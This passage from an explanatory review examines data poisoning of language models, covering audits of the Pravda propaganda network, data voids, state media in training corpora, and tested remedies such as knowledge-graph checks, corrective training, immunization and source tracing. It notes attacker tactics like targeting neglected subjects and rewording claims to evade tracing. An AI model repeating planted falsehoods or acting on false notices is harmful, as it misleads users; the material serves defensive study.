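The following month, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. It tested them on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated the false claims. People often cite this as evidence that the network has contaminated training data. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, for example, describes how crawlers might collect the network's articles for training and presents the audit as a way to detect this contamination.

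Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which tested how chatbots respond to prompts about Kremlin-linked claims under controlled conditions. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to the summary quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Pulse Z also quotes the finding that most of these references were there to debunk the claims.

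The two results don't necessarily conflict. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to spread, and Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard used very specific prompts about obscure subjects. In their own test, chatbots referred to the network mostly when answering questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly. They call these gaps "data voids" and suggest that chatbots use dubious sites there because they find little else. But their test used only 13 prompts, too few to establish how common the problem is across all subjects.

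### Did the chatbots learn the claims or look them up?

Many chatbots can answer a question by searching the web and adding text from the pages they find to the model's prompt, which is called retrieval. A false page can influence answers this way within hours of publication, but only while the search returns it, because retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. Pretraining on a page changes them, so the page can affect answers even with search turned off.

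An audit that only counts false answers can't show whether they came from retrieval or pretraining. A link to a Pravda site suggests retrieval, but a false answer without a link could come from either, or the model may have made it up. A story newer than the model's training data can't have come from pretraining.

Much of the later work treats this as a search problem. Lawfare describes how stories from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread across so many sites that they turn up in search results, which chatbots then summarise. In *SWARM*, by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the pages that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, because mainstream sites carried such pages too. Counting references to known disinformation sites, as Alyukov and colleagues did, may therefore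 miss much of the propaganda that chatbots find through search.

Data voids also don't rule out manipulation, although the subtitle of *LLMs grooming or data voids?* contrasts the two. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that earlier research suggests hostile states may target these voids deliberately. A subject with few reliable pages for a search engine to find also has few in a training corpus. If a developer did collect the Pravda sites, the claims that work best through search might also be the easiest for the model to learn.

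The network has published enough text to make this a reasonable worry. If its 2024 articles averaged 600 tokens, they would total about 2.2 billion tokens, or 0.07% of a corpus the size of Dolma. Much less would survive filtering, because the articles are in dozens of languages and repeat text from elsewhere, so a duplicate filter would catch them more easily than Alber's articles. They also cover many subjects, and NewsGuard counted 207 false claims among them. The developers of TildeOpen considered the risk serious enough to exclude the network's domains from their pretraining data.

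These studies neither show nor rule out that a commercial model learned a false claim from the Pravda network in pretraining. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and the later audits haven't documented one. Outsiders can't easily check because companies rarely disclose what their corpora contain. With an open corpus, researchers could count the network's pages directly and compare models trained with and without them.

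There is better evidence that ordinary propaganda is in the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compared 118 million state media articles with web crawls. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, which leaves much less independent text to offset it than there is in English. In the English crawls, outlets with government-controlled editorial lines accounted for 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

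The same researchers cite *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues on how government narratives in training corpora affect models' answers. The paper may describe the closest thing to a real case of propaganda entering a model through pretraining. But state media publish mainly for people, and much of what they print is slanted or selective without being false. A government that controls the press in a language can shape what a model learns in that language without trying to poison its training data.

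## Which remedies have been tested, and how well do they work?

Alber and colleagues tried three ordinary remedies on their poisoned vaccine models, and none significantly reduced the share of harmful passages. A separate check on the model's output worked better, but it raised many false alarms. Other researchers have tried to correct models through further training, or to trace false answers to their source documents.

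### A warning, a library and more training

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes the three remedies. The researchers tested prompting and retrieval on the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.001% poison. For prompting, they began every prompt with a sentence telling the model to keep to evidence-based medicine and "ensure your responses are not harmful or dangerous". For retrieval, a program searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each prompt and placed it before the prompt. They tested the third remedy, fine-tuning, on a model with a hundred times as much poison (0.1%), training it on ten passes through MedQuAD, a set of 16,407 medical questions and answers.

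These remedies could be expected to fail on these particular models. The models had no instruction training, so an instruction to give safe answers was just more text to continue. They hadn't learned to use retrieved text either, and the search found only nine different abstracts for all the prompts. The abstract closest to a fragment such as "MMR vaccine dangers" may well be a study of side effects that doesn't contradict any false claim. The fine-tuning examples covered medicine in general, and the researchers tested the model on the same fragments as before, which don't look like questions.

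The tests could also have missed a remedy that worked. If the reviewers read about 130 passages per version, the number estimated earlier for the main vaccine test, a remedy that removed the whole excess, cutting the harmful share from 7.3% back to 2.5%, had only a 55% chance of giving a significant result. One that removed half of it had about a 20% chance. The reviewers may have read even fewer passages, because the supplement mentions 30 prompts for the retrieval test and then 20 completions. Thirty passages would include about two harmful ones, and even a drop to zero would not be significant.

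Models that follow instructions provide better evidence about warnings. Slocum and colleagues trained chatbots on false claims, and most of the claims persisted when the chatbots were warned about the false training. Warnings seem to work better when the false text is in the prompt. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent false notices, such as requests for payment, to five ordinary chat models that had simulated tools for acting on them. A short warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%.

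The difference makes sense, because a model can compare a suspicious notice with what it learned in training. If it learned the falsehood in training, a warning doesn't give it more accurate information to compare the falsehood with.

### Checking claims against a medical graph

Alber and colleagues' own remedy leaves the model as it is and screens what it writes. It relies on a knowledge graph, whose entries each link two medical concepts by a relationship. The researchers used a graph called BIOS, which its developers extracted automatically from PubMed, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 entries. The check works as follows:

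1. GPT-4 reads a passage and turns its medical claims into triplets of the form (origin, relation, target).
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches converts each part of the triplet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The program finds the concepts and relations in the graph with the closest embeddings, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, it ignores the inexact ones.
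3. The program looks for the resulting triplet in the graph, and treats the claim as false if it isn't there.
4. If the original relation contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict.

The researchers give the example "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has hardly any negative relations, so the closest one is "may treat", and the candidate becomes (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke). The graph contains no such entry, so the program would normally reject the claim. Because the sentence says "does not treat", the program reverses the result and correctly accepts the claim.

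As this example shows, the program accepts a denial whenever the graph lacks the corresponding positive statement. If a drug treats a disease but the graph omits that fact, the program would reject the true claim that the drug works and accept the false claim that it doesn't.

### What a precision of 0.803 means

For whole passages, Alber and colleagues report four measures, in which a "positive" is a harmful passage:

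- Recall is the share of harmful passages that the check flags (0.919).
- Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful (0.803).
- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall (0.857).
- Accuracy is the share of all passages, harmful or harmless, that the check classifies correctly (0.781).

A precision of 0.803 means that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. This doesn't tell us how many of the harmless passages the check flagged, but the four measures together do. If a share $h$ of the test passages was harmful, the missed passages and the false alarms must add up to all the errors:

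$$h\left[(1-R) + R\left(\tfrac{1}{P}-1\right)\right] = 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

This gives $h \approx 0.71$. The supplement's passage results for a second graph and two other embedding models all lead to nearly the same share, which suggests that the reconstruction is right. Out of 1,000 test passages, the results would then be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless | 161 | 124 |

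The check flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Most passages in this test set were harmful, so flagging every passage would have given an F1 of 0.834, not far below the check's 0.857.

In practice, most passages would be harmless. Suppose 73 of 1,000 passages are harmful, as in the vaccine test at 0.001%. At the same error rates, the check would flag about 67 of the harmful passages and 524 of the 927 harmless ones, so only 11% of its warnings would be correct. It might still help choose which passages a doctor should read, but a chatbot that withheld every flagged answer would withhold more than half of its harmless ones.

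The errors in real passages must come mostly from GPT-4's extraction or from true statements that the graph lacks, because the matching step is accurate on its own. When the researchers tested it on triplets taken directly from the graph, mixed with shuffled false ones, recall was 0.988 and precision 1.000. They also tried UMLS, a larger and better-known medical database, but with it the method recognised only about 11% of the true relationships. UMLS has no path, for example, from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

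### Where a graph can't help

A knowledge graph reflects the literature at the time it was built, so the check would flag a true statement about a newer treatment along with the false ones. Disputed questions are harder still, because the answer depends on which papers the graph's builders used. BIOS also extracts its relationships automatically from PubMed, so a false claim that appears in enough papers could end up in the graph.

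Many fields have no suitable knowledge graph. There is no obvious one for wars, elections or printer comparisons, and even in medicine, Alber and colleagues found that most published graphs cover genes and other basic science rather than treatment.

A triplet also leaves out much of what makes a medical claim dangerous. A passage recommending ten times the normal dose of a drug and one recommending the normal dose could both become (drug, may treat, disease), and both would pass the check.

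The extraction depends on GPT-4, which is instructed to omit relationships that are too vague. Omitted relationships aren't checked, so a harmful passage that avoids definite statements may get through. If GPT-4 misinterprets a sentence, the program checks a claim that the passage didn't make. If GPT-4 or a successor had trained on the same poisoned pages as the model it was checking, it might make this error on the harmful passages in particular. That last risk is a conjecture, but it's smaller than the risk of using the second model to judge whether claims are true, because extraction doesn't require that judgment.

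### More clean training

Another idea is to keep training the model on clean text until it forgets the falsehood. Backdoors do fade this way in some experiments, and SFT removed most of the brand preferences planted in the larger propaganda models. But Tian and Rizoiu found no such fading for false capitals. They gave poisoned Qwen models 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the planted city increased in every run, with the total rising from 121 to 146 of 165. Similar experiments with SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma models also left the planted answers in place.

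Training on text about other subjects does not directly push a model to change its answer about France. The increase is harder to explain, but part of it could come from models answering more directly after the extra training, because the test counts only answers that start with the planted city.

Training on the true statements worked much better on direct questions, though some corrected models then failed the capital-guessing game described earlier. To test whether extra training alone caused these failures, Tian and Rizoiu compared correction with an equal amount of training on unrelated text, starting from both clean and poisoned models. Measured against training on unrelated text, correction lowered accuracy by 67.3, 27.3 and 72.4 percentage points more in the poisoned models than in the clean ones across the three runs. The corrected poisoned models also did worse on questions that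 didn't depend on which capital they favoured, answering 39.1% correctly compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

Correction did far less damage to models that had originally seen false and true statements side by side. It raised their preference for the true capital to 98.8%, while their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. So a developer can probably correct a known falsehood in such a model without severely damaging it. But all these models had learned the falsehoods in continued pretraining, and the correction experiments that Tian and Rizoiu report in detail used one small model and three runs.

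### Training on labelled falsehoods

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "model immunization", which means fine-tuning a model on false claims that are explicitly labelled as false and paired with corrections. This is meant to teach the model to recognise misinformation in general, not just to correct individual facts. The model would do this partly by recognising stylistic signs, such as invented citations or the phrase "some experts believe". The paper has been accepted at a 2026 conference, according to its project page.

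The researchers collected 1,611 political, health and science claims that fact-checkers had rejected, and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions with true answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They fine-tuned four open chat models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture, and tested them on 200 other false claims and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

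On average, the models rejected 45.8% of the false claims before immunization and 76.0% after. TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the MMLU score fell by only half a point. Raising the dose from 5% to 20% increased Mistral's rejection rate from 79.0% to 85.0%, but its MMLU score was then 3.2 points lower than before immunization. A model immunized with only health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims, so some of the effect carried over to other subjects.

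The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The training could push a model in that direction, because all the bare claims in the training mixture were false, while the true material came as questions and answers. A model could therefore learn to reject any bare claim without learning to tell true claims from false ones. The improvement on TruthfulQA counts somewhat against this explanation, but that benchmark also rewards scepticism. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that an immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all. Testing the model on true claims in the same format would show how often it wrongly rejects them.

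Kanaan and colleagues used a better design for a related purpose. They fine-tuned two chat models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the requested action, and compared them with models trained only on genuine notices. The training reduced harmful actions in response to real scams and false claims that the models hadn't seen. But the protection was weaker when the researchers didn't first ask the model to rate the notice's credibility, and how much the training hurt performance on legitimate tasks varied between the models.

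Neither team tested a model that had been deliberately poisoned during pretraining. Raza's four models had presumably picked up popular myths from the web, which fact-checkers know well. A planted claim about an obscure drug wouldn't be in a fact-checking database, and Alber's false articles imitated research papers, so their style would do little to help a model detect them. A model that had learned the planted claim as ordinary medicine might not reject it, even after being trained to reject other falsehoods.

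### Tracing a false answer to its source

A developer who could find the documents behind a false answer could delete them and look for others from the same source. The simplest method is to search the corpus for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for open OLMo models, whose training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. It sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest passages that the answer shares with the training data, keeps the least common ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

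Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the answer. A page that quotes a myth to refute it would match just as well as one that spreads it. Word-for-word search also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse on longer pieces of computer code when the variables were renamed, because each new name broke the match. This is a serious limitation for tracing planted falsehoods, because an attacker can word the same claim differently in each article.

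Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested tracing methods that use meaning as well as wording. They wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented people, places and things, and continued pretraining nine chat models on them. They then asked the models questions about the articles and had a tracing program rank the documents by how well they supported each answer. To make the ranking harder, they included altered versions of the articles that kept the topic and much of the wording but lacked the fact in question.

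Their best method was a small network that compares features of the answer with features of each document. They trained it on answers whose sources they knew, then tested it on other documents. For direct questions, it ranked a correct source among the first ten documents 77.2% of the time, but for questions that referred to the fact only indirectly, it did so 17.7% of the time. Across all five kinds of question, its success rate was 52.2%, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search methods.

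These are the most relevant tracing results for planted claims, because the researchers knew which documents had introduced each fact. But the program searched only a few thousand invented articles and their variants, rather than billions of web pages, and no other text competed with the invented facts. Li and colleagues also say that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

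Influence functions are meant to address cause more directly. They estimate how much the loss on an answer $z'$ would change if the developer removed a training example $z$ and trained again:

$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ describes how changing the parameters would affect the loss on one text, and the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Two texts get a high score if learning one would also help the model predict the other. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly for a language model is impossible in practice, so researchers approximate it.

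Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these scores by retraining small models. For facts such as the capital of Poland, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on a copy without the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. The copy also left out many sentences that mention only one of a fact's two names, if that name was fairly rare. Among the facts that only the first model learned, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names on Wikipedia text, and at most 35% did on another corpus. With one of the three approximations, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

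Deleting the documents that a tracing program finds may not be enough to remove a false claim, and the only sure way to find out is to retrain the model. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model had learned about 660 of the facts that the corpus supported. A second model, trained without the relevant sentences, missed only 261 of these and still got about 60% right. It may have guessed from related facts, or the filter may have missed some sentences. A planted falsehood should be easier to remove than a true fact, because related facts don't usually point to it.

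### What must the defender already know?

| Remedy | What the defender needs | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Nothing about the claim | No significant improvement in the vaccine model; most planted claims survived in chatbots |
| Retrieval | A trusted library on the subject | No significant improvement, in a model not trained to use it |
| Fine-tuning on medical questions | The general field | No significant improvement |
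| Knowledge graph | A graph of the field | Flags 92% of harmful passages and about 56% of harmless ones |
| Clean training on other subjects | Nothing about the claim | Planted capitals remained |
| Training on true statements | The exact claim and the correct answer | Restores direct answers, but not always decisions |
| Immunization | A collection of known falsehoods | Not tested on models poisoned in pretraining |
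| Tracing | A suspicious answer and the training data | Finds a correct source in the top ten about half the time, in a small collection |

Training on true statements was the remedy that worked best on direct questions, but it requires the defender to have already found the false claim. An attacker can make that less likely by choosing a neglected subject. Filtering the corpus before training would avoid this problem if filters could recognise false claims, but the filters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* mostly selected for other things.

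The knowledge graph is the main exception, because it can flag a planted claim that nobody suspected. It also works on a commercial model whose parameters and training data are secret, whereas tracing requires the training corpus, which mostly limits it to the developer. A developer could use the graph to flag suspicious answers, ask a doctor to confirm which are false, and trace those to their source documents. None of these studies tried the whole sequence.
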